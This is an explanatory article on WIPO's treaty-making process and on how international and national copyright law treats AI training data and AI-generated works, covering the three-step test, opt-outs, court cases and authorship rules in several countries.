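# WIPO and copyright in AI training data and AI-generated works

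## How WIPO makes copyright rules and where it discusses AI

Generative AI models learn to produce text, images, music and code from very large collections of existing material, much of it under copyright. Courts and legislatures in each country decide whether developers need permission, or owe payment, to copy those works for training, and whether anyone owns copyright in what the trained models produce. Their decisions are subject to limits set by international treaties. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency in Geneva, administers the main copyright treaties.

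WIPO cannot legislate. Its member states negotiate treaties, and a country takes on new obligations only when it joins one. The member states have discussed generative AI in WIPO's copyright committee since 2024 but had adopted no rule on it by mid-2026. This is less surprising given that copyright rules at WIPO usually take a long time to make.

### Who decides

WIPO began as two small secretariats that governments set up, one for the Paris Convention of 1883, on industrial property such as patents and trademarks, and the other for the Berne Convention of 1886, on copyright. Governments merged the two in 1893. The merged office became WIPO in 1970 and a UN agency in 1974, according to WIPO's *IOD GRC Opinion, Building Blocks* (2026), an internal oversight report. WIPO counted 193 member states in 2023. Deere Birkbeck (2014) notes in *The Governance of the World Intellectual Property Organization*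 that membership alone creates no obligations under the other treaties WIPO administers. A state has to join each of those separately.

The WIPO General Assembly, where each state has one vote, meets every year and directs the work of specialist committees. The Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights (SCCR), which the Assembly created in 1998, handles copyright. "Related rights" are the rights of performers, record producers and broadcasters. Any member state can send delegates to the committee's sessions, which generally take place twice a year and last a week. Sessions are numbered, and SCCR/48 is the May 2026 session.

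WIPO's General Rules of Procedure, last amended in July 2023 (WIPO, 2023), make a simple majority the default for decisions, while the Assembly needs two thirds of the votes cast. In practice, the committee works by consensus, so a proposal passes when no delegation objects firmly enough to stop it. One practical reason is that a state that loses a vote on a treaty can decline to join it, so outvoting that state gains little.

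In December 2025, for example, the chair declared two studies adopted, one on how audiovisual authors are paid and the other on how audiovisual performers are paid. The United States then said it supported only the study on authors, and Brazil replied that it supported both or neither, as the International Publishers Association reported from the session. The study on authors went ahead, but the proposal on performers was still waiting for agreement a year later.

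Delegations coordinate in regional groups, and each group usually states its common position before individual countries speak. The African Group and the Group of Latin American and Caribbean Countries (GRULAC) have proposed much of the recent text. Group B consists mostly of Western industrialised countries, including the United States, Japan and many European states, while Central European and Baltic states have a separate group. A group's position does not bind its members. For example, the United States and the western EU states are both in Group B but disagree about broadcasting.

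WIPO's staff, the Secretariat, circulate and translate documents, arrange interpretation and draft session reports. The Director General prepares the draft agenda, and staff may speak in a debate if the chair agrees. They cannot vote, though Deere Birkbeck observes that the Secretariat can still affect the agenda and members' decisions.

Accredited observers, including publishers, collecting societies, libraries and technology associations, may speak when the chair invites them. They cannot vote or submit proposals or amendments, so an observer that wants a text considered needs a government to submit it. At SCCR/47, the committee accredited ten more organisations, most of them representing creators or rights holders, such as the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance and the Danish Rights Alliance.

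### The rules already in place

Any new rule on AI would add to two existing treaties. The Berne Convention covers literary and artistic works and has more than 180 member countries. The WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996 adapts Berne for the internet. Four of their rules matter for what follows.

**Minimum rights.** Each member country must give authors from the other member countries exclusive rights, including the right to authorise reproduction, translation, adaptation and public performance. Protection for most works must last at least the author's life plus 50 years. The 1996 treaty added a right to control whether works are made available online. Countries may give more protection than these minimums.

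Under the rule of **national treatment**, a country must give authors from other member countries the same protection as its own authors. A Kenyan novelist who complains of copying in Japan relies on Japanese law, on the same terms as a Japanese novelist. The law of the country where someone claims protection therefore applies, and the same act can be lawful in one country and infringing in another.

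A member country must automatically protect authors from other member countries, without first requiring formalities such as registering the work, depositing a copy or printing a notice.

**Exceptions within the three-step test.** An exception is a rule that allows a use without the owner's permission, with or without payment. Article 9(2) of Berne leaves countries free to permit reproduction under three conditions, all of which must hold:

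1. the exception covers "certain special cases";
2. the reproduction does not conflict with "a normal exploitation of the work";
3. it does not "unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the author".

Berne applies this test to the right of reproduction. Article 10 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty extends it to the other rights in both treaties. In an agreed statement on that article, the 1996 negotiators confirmed that countries may "carry forward and appropriately extend into the digital environment" their existing exceptions, and may devise new ones. The Centre on Knowledge Governance, a research group that favours wider exceptions, quotes the statement in its timeline of the committee's work. Neither treaty defines a "special case" or a "normal exploitation", and much of the argument about AI training is about what those terms mean.

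### From committee to treaty

A new treaty normally starts as an item on the committee's agenda. Delegates hear studies and exchange views, sometimes for years, before they agree to negotiate a text. The General Assembly can give the committee a mandate that sets the aim and limits of the work. When the committee thinks a draft is ready, it recommends that the Assembly convene a diplomatic conference, a meeting of states held only to finish and adopt the treaty. Each state then decides whether to ratify it, which can also be slow. The WIPO Copyright Treaty needed 30 states to join and took effect only in 2002.

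Under the procedure of the last two conferences, the draft sent to the conference (the basic text) could be changed only by consensus, according to the Centre on Knowledge Governance's *Analysis of Agenda Items for WIPO SCCR 48* (2026). A government that dislikes a clause therefore has a strong reason to oppose it in committee, before the draft reaches the conference.

The Marrakesh Treaty of 2013, which lets people make and share accessible copies of books for blind readers, went through the whole process. Chile first asked the committee to take up exceptions in 2004. In 2009 Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay proposed a treaty text from the World Blind Union. The United States, the European Union and the African Group each responded with its own draft in 2010. The EU wanted only a recommendation, while the African Group wanted to cover libraries, education and research as well. By 2011 the United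 States, the EU and a number of mostly Latin American countries backed a single proposal limited to people with print disabilities. The treaty came nine years after Chile's request, even though the exception was narrow and its beneficiaries drew a lot of sympathy.

Negotiations at WIPO can produce something other than a treaty. The Assembly's 2012 mandate on exceptions, as quoted in an African Group proposal that WIPO circulated, lists a model law and a joint recommendation as alternatives. The committee and the Secretariat also produce work that nobody negotiates as law.

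| Product | Who produces it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States, at a diplomatic conference | Binds the states that join |
| Joint recommendation | WIPO's assemblies | None directly; countries may follow it in their own laws |
| Model law | States or experts, depending on the mandate | None; a legislature may copy it |
| Guide | The Secretariat, often with an outside expert | None; explains treaties or describes good practice |
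| Toolkit | Outside experts, after comments from states | None; sets out practical options |
| Study | Outside experts or the Secretariat | None; informs debate |

Hard and soft law are less distinct than the table suggests. WIPO's joint recommendation on well-known trademarks uses "shall" throughout, as a treaty would, but is not binding. Guides can also influence ministries and judges more than their status implies, which is why people dispute what they say. The Centre on Knowledge Governance objects to WIPO's recent guide to the copyright treaties because, on the centre's reading, it suggests that open-ended exceptions such as American fair use fail the three-step test. The African Group has responded with its own clause on how to interpret the test.

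### How long consensus takes

Broadcasting is the worst case. The committee has discussed better protection for broadcasters at every session since 1998, and at two special sessions in 2007, according to WIPO's *Report on the Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights (SCCR)* (2026). Delegates broadly agree that the aim is to stop others from stealing broadcast signals. In 2006 the Assembly restricted the project to broadcasters "in the traditional sense" and to a "signal-based approach", but delegations still disagree about what that allows. The current draft would give broadcasters rights over recordings of their broadcasts (Article 7) and over stored programmes (Article 8). The United States opposes both articles, the African Group opposes Article 8, and the EU largely supports the text as it stands. Brazil has suggested either holding a conference on the current draft or taking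 the subject off the agenda for a while. After SCCR/48, the chair was to write another informal paper setting out options on the three areas still in dispute, according to WIPO's summary of the session.

Work on exceptions has moved a little faster, mainly because of the Marrakesh Treaty. For libraries, archives, education and research, the committee has worked under the 2012 mandate without producing an instrument. The African Group, India and Pakistan have often pressed for a binding one, while the United States, the EU and the Central European and Baltic group have backed only non-binding work. At SCCR/47, the committee had three rival texts before it. The Centre on Knowledge Governance's *Breakthrough at SCCR48* welcomed the next session as the first since 2018 at which the committee embraced text-based work on the subject. The step was modest, as the chair is to prepare an informal document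 on preservation, education and people with other disabilities.

Even a decision to commission research can take more than a year. In April 2025, Canada proposed a study of copyright in technical standards. It failed to win consensus for the study that December, but won approval for a revised version in May 2026.

WIPO's member states concluded two treaties in 2024, one on industrial designs and one on genetic resources, but the committee responsible for genetic resources dated from 2000. They have concluded no copyright treaty since the Marrakesh Treaty. The mandates that still govern the copyright committee's work on broadcasting and exceptions date from 2006 and 2012, each eight years after the subject reached the committee. AI has no such mandate, and the committee discusses it under "other matters", as part of "copyright in the digital environment". The committee could make that topic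 a standing agenda item without asking the Assembly, but a treaty would require the Assembly to convene a conference.

### Where WIPO discusses AI

WIPO discusses AI and copyright in four venues, but only the Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights (SCCR) can start work on a text that could become a copyright treaty. Its work on AI has so far been limited to information sessions, which are half-days of invited talks where no decisions are made, and one study on AI training. The committee is due to debate the study at its 49th session (SCCR/49), scheduled for 30 November to 4 December 2026.

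The WIPO Secretariat opened the WIPO Conversation in September 2019 as a public discussion of intellectual property and AI, and later widened it to other new technologies. A 2020 issues paper set out the early questions, including who, if anyone, is the author of a machine's output. The March 2024 session dealt with training data, and the November 2024 session dealt with whether the law should protect AI outputs. Governments, companies, academics and artists take part. They do not negotiate, and each session produces a record of views.

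The AI Infrastructure Interchange is for engineers more than lawyers. WIPO launched it on 17 March 2026, after first planning to start in December 2025 and then announcing a launch for 18 March. Its technical network has more than 90 experts from technology firms, rights holders, universities and civil society. Their first job is to map the existing copyright infrastructure, meaning the identifiers, metadata, watermarks and rights databases that let a computer identify a work and its owner. WIPO's factsheet *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange (AIII)* describes the interchange as a neutral space that does not set policy or legal standards.

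That assurance is true, but technical choices can still favour some legal approaches over others. If a common machine-readable signal for refusing AI training came into wide use, a law that allows training unless the owner objects would be much easier to run, and easier to defend, than it is today. The Centre on Knowledge Governance's *From AI Policy to AI Infrastructure* (2026) raises a similar concern and adds that the technical work was under way months before member states had a dedicated meeting on WIPO's AI programme as a whole.

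That meeting was the first Global Forum on IP and AI, in Geneva on 9 and 10 November 2026. It is open to member states, observers and the public, covers patents and other rights as well as copyright, and consists of presentations and panels. WIPO plans to hold it every year. According to *首届知识产权和人工智能全球论坛聚焦治理新挑战* (Wang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Director General Daren Tang asked the opening session what the intellectual property system should protect and encourage in the age of AI, how the system can adapt faster, and how creators, AI developers and the public can arrive at licensing and payment arrangements that work. Tang also called for an approach that keeps human creativity at the centre, and pointed to metadata, watermarking and licensing models as practical places to start.

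## Training on copyrighted works and exceptions for text and data mining

The treaties give authors control over only certain uses of a book. Anyone may read a novel, learn from it and write another in the same genre. Reproduction is the controlled act that matters most for training, because developers copy works at several points when building a model. Whether training needs permission depends on which of those copies legally count as reproductions, and on whether an exception covers them.

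### One novel, from web page to chatbot

If a website has the full text of a novel by the Kenyan author mentioned earlier, a developer's crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, can save a copy. Article 9(1) of Berne gives authors the right to authorise reproduction "in any manner or form", and in 1996 the negotiators of the WIPO Copyright Treaty stated that storing a work digitally counts as reproduction. Hardly anyone denies that scraping makes a copy. The disputes are about whether the website had the novel lawfully, whether the crawler got round a paywall, and whose law applies if the server is in another country.

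Engineers then remove menus, page numbers and duplicates, and store the novel in a dataset with millions of other texts. The stored file is another reproduction, and a lasting one. According to a Verfassungsblog (2025) discussion of EU and US law, such copying is generally illegal unless an exemption applies. People disagree about how long a developer may keep the file, and about whether a company may train on a dataset that a research body compiled under a research exception.

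During training, software splits the novel into short pieces of text and loads them into memory in batches. The model predicts each next piece, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the error. The copies in memory may last only a moment. The treaties are least clear about such temporary copies, since the 1996 conference dropped a draft article on them after states failed to agree. EU law is broader and expressly covers "temporary or permanent" reproduction. On that basis Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General (an independent adviser to the EU's Court of Justice), concluded in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that using works to train a language model involves reproducing them. The Opinion concerns a case in which Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. A doctrinal article on the same case, *Generative AI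 and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025), had said only that training "may involve" reproduction.

A model's finished weights hold statistical relationships learned from the text and contain no file that anyone could open and read. Yet researchers have extracted verbatim or near-verbatim passages of some books from some models, so those models have memorised them. Senftleben (2022) wrote on data mining just before ChatGPT appeared and did not have to deal with this problem. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to find a copy of a work in a model only where the work is easy to extract, a result they call unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the cases but had stopped by July 2026.

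European courts split in November 2025 on whether a model's weights can contain copies of the works it was trained on. The High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the training pictures. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics they had memorised. If the weights contain a novel, everyone who downloads the model makes another copy of it, and an exception for training may not cover that copy.

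Finally, when a user asks the chatbot about the book, an answer that prints a chapter is a reproduction, but a plot summary in new words usually is not. Copyright does not protect a prose style. There is still dispute over how close an answer must come to the original to count as a reproduction, and whether the user or the provider is responsible.

Szpunar's main advice in Like Company is about this last stage. It concerns a chatbot that fetches articles from the web when a user asks a question, which is different from training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the Opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar would consider whether the chatbot got past technical barriers and whether its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. He would hold the provider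 responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has taken no credible measures against them. The right at issue belongs to press publishers, so the novelist could borrow the reasoning but not rely on the right.

### The three-step test applied to training

A country could let anyone copy any lawfully accessible work to train any model, with no payment and no way for the owner to refuse. The most detailed guidance on whether the three-step test would allow this comes from a World Trade Organization panel rather than WIPO. In 2000 the panel applied a nearly identical test, in the trade treaty TRIPS, to a US law that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying. The panel's reading does not bind WIPO's members as an interpretation of Berne, but lawyers on both sides use it.

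The panel interpreted a "special case" as one that is clearly defined and narrow in scope and reach. It faulted the American exemption partly because most eating and drinking places qualified. A general training exception is easy to define, but it applies to every kind of work and every developer, from university laboratories to the largest companies. Its defenders can argue that it covers a single purpose and that the public does not read the copies, but this argument would be stronger for an exception restricted to research, where the purpose limits who benefits.

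"Normal exploitation" is the hardest condition for such a law to meet. On the panel's reading, a use conflicts with normal exploitation when it competes with the ways owners normally make money from the work, including ways likely to become important. Rights holders point to licences such as the one HarperCollins offered some nonfiction authors in November 2024, which would pay $2,500 a book to let a technology company train on their work for three years. If the law made training free, few companies would go on paying. The novelist may also lose sales if people use the model to produce cheap novels in the same genre.

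Developers reply that the model takes facts and patterns from the novel, such as how sentences fit together and what tends to follow a murder in chapter one. Under Article 2 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty, copyright protects expression but not ideas, procedures or mathematical concepts. On this view, copyright does not recognise the lost licence fee as a harm, because no fee was due for using unprotected material. The claim of a lost fee is also circular, since developers would pay for training licences only if the law already required them.

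Senftleben argued more ambitiously that mining does not touch the expressive core of a work and so arguably falls outside the international rules altogether. That is persuasive for a program that counts word frequencies, but weaker for a generative model, which learns from the author's choice and order of words and can produce text that can be sold to the same readers. The reply is also limited because someone copied the whole protected text to get the unprotected patterns that the model ends up with. The circularity objection weakens somewhat with each licence that a developer signs, although a developer may sign one to avoid a lawsuit or to get cleaner files, without conceding that it needed permission.

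Under the last condition, an exception may harm authors, but not unreasonably. The report of the 1967 conference that wrote the test into Berne gave the example of photocopying. Very large numbers of copies would conflict with normal exploitation, so the law could not permit them at all. A smaller but still substantial number, made in industrial firms, might be acceptable if the law provided fair payment. This distinction matters for any country that plans to replace permission with a royalty, because payment can remedy unreasonable prejudice but not a conflict with normal exploitation.

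Szpunar concluded that the EU's mining exception, when interpreted to cover training, meets all three conditions. But owners can opt out of that exception, so the conclusion does not extend to a law without an opt-out. The hypothetical law above looks vulnerable, mainly because it may conflict with the normal exploitation of works, and more so if licensing grows. No international tribunal has decided whether an exception for AI training meets the three conditions.

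### Whether an opt-out is a forbidden formality

An opt-out protects the licensing market by letting owners refuse, but it creates a different treaty problem. Article 5(2) of Berne provides that authors' enjoyment and exercise of their rights "shall not be subject to any formality". Under an opt-out, a novelist loses control over mining unless she adds the correct line of code to a website. Critics say this makes exercising the reproduction right depend on a formality, much as old registration rules did.

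The usual reply is that the novelist has the full right from the moment of writing, and the reservation only narrows an exception that the law makes to that right. On this view, a country that may allow mining outright may also allow it unless the author objects. Berne has a similar rule in Article 10*bis*, which lets countries permit newspapers to reprint articles on current economic, political or religious topics unless the right to do so is "expressly reserved".

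This is a good reply, but it assumes that the country could have allowed mining outright, which depends on the three-step test. If a broad training exception passes that test only because authors can opt out, then authors do have to act to keep a right that Berne guarantees them. The newspaper rule can also support either side, because it shows that Berne's drafters knew how to write an opt-out and did so for one narrow use.

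In 2016 the Court of Justice cited Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention when it ruled against a French scheme for digitising out-of-print books, which gave authors six months to object. But that scheme handed the authors' rights to a collecting society rather than creating an exception to them. An opt-out is probably compatible with Berne if it is easy to use and the exception would be defensible without it.

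Opt-outs are hard to use in practice. The novelist can put a notice on a personal website but not on a bookseller's site or a pirate copy. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), written for a European Commission consultation in October, says that there is no agreed standard for opting out and that existing signals, such as robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid, are not respected. It proposes a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs, which would let an author object once for every copy of a book. The registry would also look much more like the registration systems that Berne abolished, at least if it became the only valid way to object.

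### The same novel under five national rules

Because the law of the place of copying normally applies, the novelist's position changes from country to country.

| Where training happens | Can the novelist refuse? | Payment | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, except for scientific research by certain institutions | Only by agreement | In force; first Court of Justice judgment pending |
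| Japan | Generally no | None | In force since 2019 |
| Singapore | No | None | In force since 2021 |
| United States | Only if training is not fair use | None if it is fair use | In litigation |
| India | No | Royalty fixed under the scheme | Proposal |

The European Union's Directive 2019/790 has two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets universities, other research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine lawfully accessible works for scientific research, and copyright owners cannot prevent this by contract or by opting out. Article 4 lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose, including a commercial one, unless the copyright owner has expressly reserved the right. A company could therefore train on a novel that the publisher had posted openly without a reservation.

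The main doubt about Article 4 was whether "mining" includes training a generative model. In the Opinion of 3 November 2026, Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the two questions on training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because the publishers' right covers "online use" of a press publication, which training is not. For completeness, Szpunar added that the mining exception generally allows training without permission, but warned that some of these views were provisional. The Opinion does not bind the Court, which has only begun to deliberate and may well leave training for another case. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026) notes that Hungarian courts have already referred two more disputes over generative AI.

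Scholars differ on what the ruling should achieve. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, from a group of academics, warned that a rash decision could leave Europe licensing AI services from foreign multinationals without settling who consents or who gets paid. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta funded, prefers the EU's opt-out to requiring developers to license every work, but wants clear, machine-readable reservations. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the Opinion assumes publishers can bargain with a company like Google, something no competition authority has found. The same doubt applies to novelists, whose right to refuse earns them money only if a developer would rather pay than leave their books out.

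**Japan.** Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act permits any use that is not meant to let people enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in the work. Training generally qualifies, for companies as well as researchers. The exception does not cover uses that would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. In its 2024 guidance, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gave the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The agency also said the exception does not cover training meant to reproduce a particular author's creative expression, so a developer who trained a model to print passages from a novel would need permission.

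Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 allows copying for "computational data analysis", which includes using works as examples to improve a computer program. The developer must have lawful access to the work, may not use the copy for another purpose, and may share it only for limited reasons such as checking results. A publisher can charge for access, but cannot use subscription terms to forbid the analysis, because contracts cannot override the exception.

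The United States has no specific exception for text and data mining. Courts decide case by case whether a use is fair, weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. In June 2025, two California judges ruled for AI companies on training, for different reasons. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the court found training on books highly transformative but held that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. In Kadrey v. Meta, the authors lost because they had brought too little evidence of market harm, and the judge suggested that others could win by showing that AI-written books would flood the market. Both judges refused to count lost licensing fees for training as market harm.

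A Delaware court had reached the opposite result that February, in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence. Ross had used summaries of court decisions to build a competing, non-generative legal search tool, and the judge did consider the potential market for training data. On appeal, the Third Circuit panel asked what Ross copied, why, and whether its product competed with the original, according to Law360's *4 Key Takeaways From 3rd Circ. Arguments Over AI Training*. District court rulings do not bind other courts, and the number of cases is still rising. Lemley and Cooper counted more than a hundred pending suits in 2026, and *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reported eight new ones that month. The novelist's strongest points under the 2025 rulings would be a pirated source and evidence of lost sales.

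In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a statutory licence that would let developers train on any lawfully accessed work. Copyright owners would not be able to refuse, and developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body for distribution to owners. In its note for the May 2026 session, the Centre on Knowledge Governance still listed India among the countries with studies or proposals in this area.

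Suppose, to use invented figures, that a developer earns $500 million a year from its models and pays a 1% royalty, which creates a pool of $5 million. If a fifth of the pool goes to books and 400,000 titles share it equally, each title earns $2.50 a year. An even split with the publisher leaves the author with $1.25, or $12.50 if ten such developers pay. A higher rate would increase that amount, as could a rule that paid more for longer or more heavily used books, although the developer may not know which books those are. Under the scheme, no one has to find and negotiate with millions of owners. But as described above, if training conflicts with the normal exploitation of works, it fails the three-step test even if the developer pays a royalty.

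### The committee's negotiation on exceptions

None of these national rules came from a WIPO decision on text and data mining. The committee could narrow the differences between them through its long-running negotiation on exceptions, which is separate from its discussions of generative AI. In December 2025, that negotiation had three rival texts, from the African Group (SCCR/47/5), the chair and vice-chair (SCCR/47/8) and the United States (SCCR/47/9 and 47/10).

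The African Group's proposal, the chair's text and the American papers all favour exceptions for research, including research with digital and online tools, according to the Centre on Knowledge Governance. They differ in how much they would require of countries. The African Group has drafted articles in the form of a legal instrument, which the South Centre's *Balancing the Global Copyright System in the Public Interest* (2026) describes as a set of mandatory minimum exceptions. The chair's text and the American papers mostly set out objectives and principles. The Centre on Knowledge Governance's list of shared topics has no separate heading for text and data mining, so it would have to fall under research. A university that mines novels to study language could plausibly rely on such a clause. A company training a commercial chatbot could not easily do so, because the 2012 mandate covers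 libraries, archives, museums, educational and research institutions, and people with disabilities.

Cross-border use is important for mining because a research team may have members in Nairobi and Berlin and a server in Singapore. The chair's text addresses it, but the American papers do not. The African Group's proposal goes furthest, with a general rule that exceptions should allow uses across borders and let copies made under them circulate. COMMUNIA (2026) notes that EU law provides for cross-border use only for digital teaching, out-of-commerce works and accessible copies for blind readers. Under the African Group's rule, the members in Nairobi could make a dataset and send it to Berlin if their mining fell within an exception.

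The African Group wants its clause on interpreting the three-step test (Article 12) to ensure that the public interest counts in applying the test. The United States treats the test as a limit to respect. An earlier American paper, set out in *Comparison of Proposed Texts on Limitations and Exceptions in SCCR 47*, encourages "well-focused" exceptions consistent with it. The centre mentions no interpretation clause in the chair's text. For AI training, Article 12 could be the most important clause in any of the drafts, because a more generous reading of the test would also help countries defend text and data mining laws that the rest of the instrument never mentions. That may be one reason for rights holders to resist it.

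Library and research groups in the A2K Coalition (2026) wanted the committee to start from the African Group's text, citing its clauses on cross-border use and the three-step test. STM, an association of academic publishers, objected in its *2026 Interventions to Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights* (2026) that a draft legal instrument was premature because states had not agreed on what form the work should take. In May 2026, according to EIFL's *Work on L&Es greenlighted at WIPO* (2026), all regional groups accepted text-based discussions without settling what form the result would take. The chair's informal paper for SCCR/49 was to draw on all the proposals.

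That paper covers preservation, disability and education, but not research or mining, although WIPO's *Summary by the Chair* (2026) keeps research institutions on the agenda. Preservation could help indirectly by letting a library digitise the novel before its last printed copies fall apart, but the library would still need a national exception to mine it. The omission is a little odd, because non-commercial research is probably the easiest part of mining to agree on. The Centre on Knowledge Governance observes that national proposals on AI training differ on payment and exclusive rights but all show an interest in letting public research and educational institutions use works. Delegations that want mining in the new text would have to bring it in through education or cross-border use, or persuade the others to add a fourth topic.

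## Whether AI-generated works can be protected

Copyright in a model's output does not depend on whether the model was trained lawfully. Someone who makes a picture with an image generator may want to stop other people from selling it. They normally need copyright in the picture to do that, and copyright normally requires an author. The Berne Convention does not define "author". Whether the picture infringes an older work is a separate question.

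### Who counts as an author under Berne

Article 2 of the Berne Convention covers "every production in the literary, scientific and artistic domain" and gives examples such as books, maps and choreography. It does not explicitly require that a person produce a work.

Most scholars nonetheless take "author" to mean a human being, because other articles make little sense otherwise. Article 3 grants protection according to the author's nationality or habitual residence. Article 6*bis* gives authors the moral rights to be named and to object to changes that would harm their "honor or reputation". The basic term of protection depends on when the author died. A computer program has no nationality, reputation or date of death. Jane Ginsburg, a copyright professor at Columbia Law School, defended the view that authors must be human in a 2018 article.

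The opposing reading, that Berne does not require a human author, relies first on terms of protection that are not based on an author's lifespan. The term for an anonymous work runs from publication, and countries may count the term for a film from its release. Article 14*bis* lets each country decide who owns the copyright in a film, and the owner is often a company. American law has long treated employers as the authors of what their staff write. The United Kingdom has protected works with no human author since 1988, and no other state has brought a case against it under Berne.

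The stronger reading of the Berne Convention is that an author must be human. The rules on films and anonymous works do not undercut this, because they deal with how long protection lasts and who owns it, and an anonymous novel still has a human author. But Berne sets only minimum rights, so countries may still choose to protect machine output. The convention also does not set how much a person must contribute when using a tool, which is the difficulty with images generated from prompts. WIPO's staff raised computer-produced works in the early 1990s, during the talks that led to the WIPO Copyright Treaty, but the finished treaty does not mention them.

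### What WIPO has asked and heard

In May 2020, two years before image generators became widely available, WIPO published *Intellectual Property policy and Artificial Intelligence*, an issues paper that its Secretariat had revised after more than 250 submissions. WIPO asked whether AI-generated works need copyright or any similar incentive at all. If they do, a country could give them ordinary copyright and would then have to decide who owns it. One suggestion was to make the AI application a legal person that people could govern and sell like a corporation. Alternatively, a country could create a separate, weaker right, perhaps with a shorter term, or treat the output as a kind of performance.

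The paper defined AI-generated output as output that AI produces "without human intervention", and AI-assisted output as output made with "material human intervention and/or direction". A picture made from a one-line prompt fits neither definition well. WIPO asked how much human input should count as material, and most later court cases have depended on that question.

The Secretariat did not choose between the options, and left the text unchanged where submissions disagreed. It said that refusing copyright would favour "the dignity of human creativity over machine creativity", while granting it would favour consumers' access to the largest number of works. Francis Gurry, WIPO's Director General at the time, still described the choice in similar terms in July 2025 and, according to China Daily (2025), thought that nobody had yet found the right balance.

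In November 2024 the WIPO Conversation covered AI outputs over two days, each of which began with an audience quiz called "Copyrightable or not?". WIPO's *Program* (2024) lists Ginsburg on a panel with Zhu Ge, a Beijing Internet Court judge who had presided over the best-known Chinese case to uphold copyright in an image generated from prompts. WIPO's chief economist, Carsten Fink, was to discuss the economic reasons for restricting protection to human output.

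Rights holders mostly opposed extending copyright to AI output. CISAC (2024), the international confederation of authors' collecting societies, told the session that copyright should reward human creative effort, and that countries should watch the international consensus before protecting AI output. It warned that different levels of protection could disrupt trade. Friedmann (2024), in *How to distinguish between Creation and Generation?*, proposed a moratorium on registering AI-generated content until people can tell it from human work.

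The copyright committee discussed this in April 2025, in the second half of an information session. WIPO's *Information Session on Copyright and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists speakers from Azerbaijan, China, Georgia, Nigeria and South Korea, along with a Canadian songwriters' association, the AI developer Pleias and the music service Deezer. The suggested questions covered how individual countries approach authorship, infringement and any special requirements for AI-generated material. Only the panel on training had a question about whether a more coordinated approach would be desirable. According to the International Publishers Association, Sylvie Forbin, WIPO's deputy head for copyright, closed the day by warning that countries were creating different legal frameworks.

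Speakers at the Global Forum in November 2026 agreed on little more than that there is a problem. Wang reports a general view that AI challenges the concepts of author and inventor, and that the system needs a new balance between incentives, competition, access and the public interest. Daren Tang called for human creators to stay at the centre. *Human creators must remain at center of copyright system* (People's Daily, 2026) reports the same call from a copyright forum a week earlier. His call does not decide between the American and Chinese approaches, since courts in both countries look for a human author but disagree about whether writing prompts is enough to qualify someone as an author.

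### Four national answers

| Country | Test | Who owns the right | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A person determined the expressive elements | That person, for those elements only | Usually life plus 70 years |
| China | The user's choices show intellectual input and personal expression | Usually the user | Life plus 50 years |
| United Kingdom | A computer generated the work and there is no human author | Whoever made the necessary arrangements | 50 years from creation |
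| Ukraine | A program generated the object without direct human participation | The program's owner or a licensed user | 25 years |

**United States.** Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture with the US Copyright Office, naming a program, the "Creativity Machine", as its sole author and himself only as its owner (D.C. Circuit, 2025). The appeals court upheld the Office's refusal, holding that the Copyright Act is best read as "making humanity a necessary condition for authorship" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 2025). Its reasoning resembles the human reading of Berne, since it relies on the Act measuring the copyright term by the author's life, letting a surviving spouse inherit rights and requiring a signature to transfer them. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to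 hear Thaler's appeal, according to *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026).

That ended Thaler's case, but the argument about prompts continues. The appeals court did not decide whether a person who made and used the AI could be the author. Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* calls this gap crucial. Wolters Kluwer's commentary on the ruling, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, welcomes the human-authorship requirement but expects its practical effect to be small.

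The Copyright Office had already concluded in a January 2025 report that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the result to be its author. A prompt conveys an idea, and the system determines how to express it. Revising the prompt many times does not change this, in the Office's view, because the user is only choosing from more results. A person can still claim copyright in their own drawing if they fed it into the system and it remains visible in the output, in their own changes to the output, or in a creative arrangement of several outputs.

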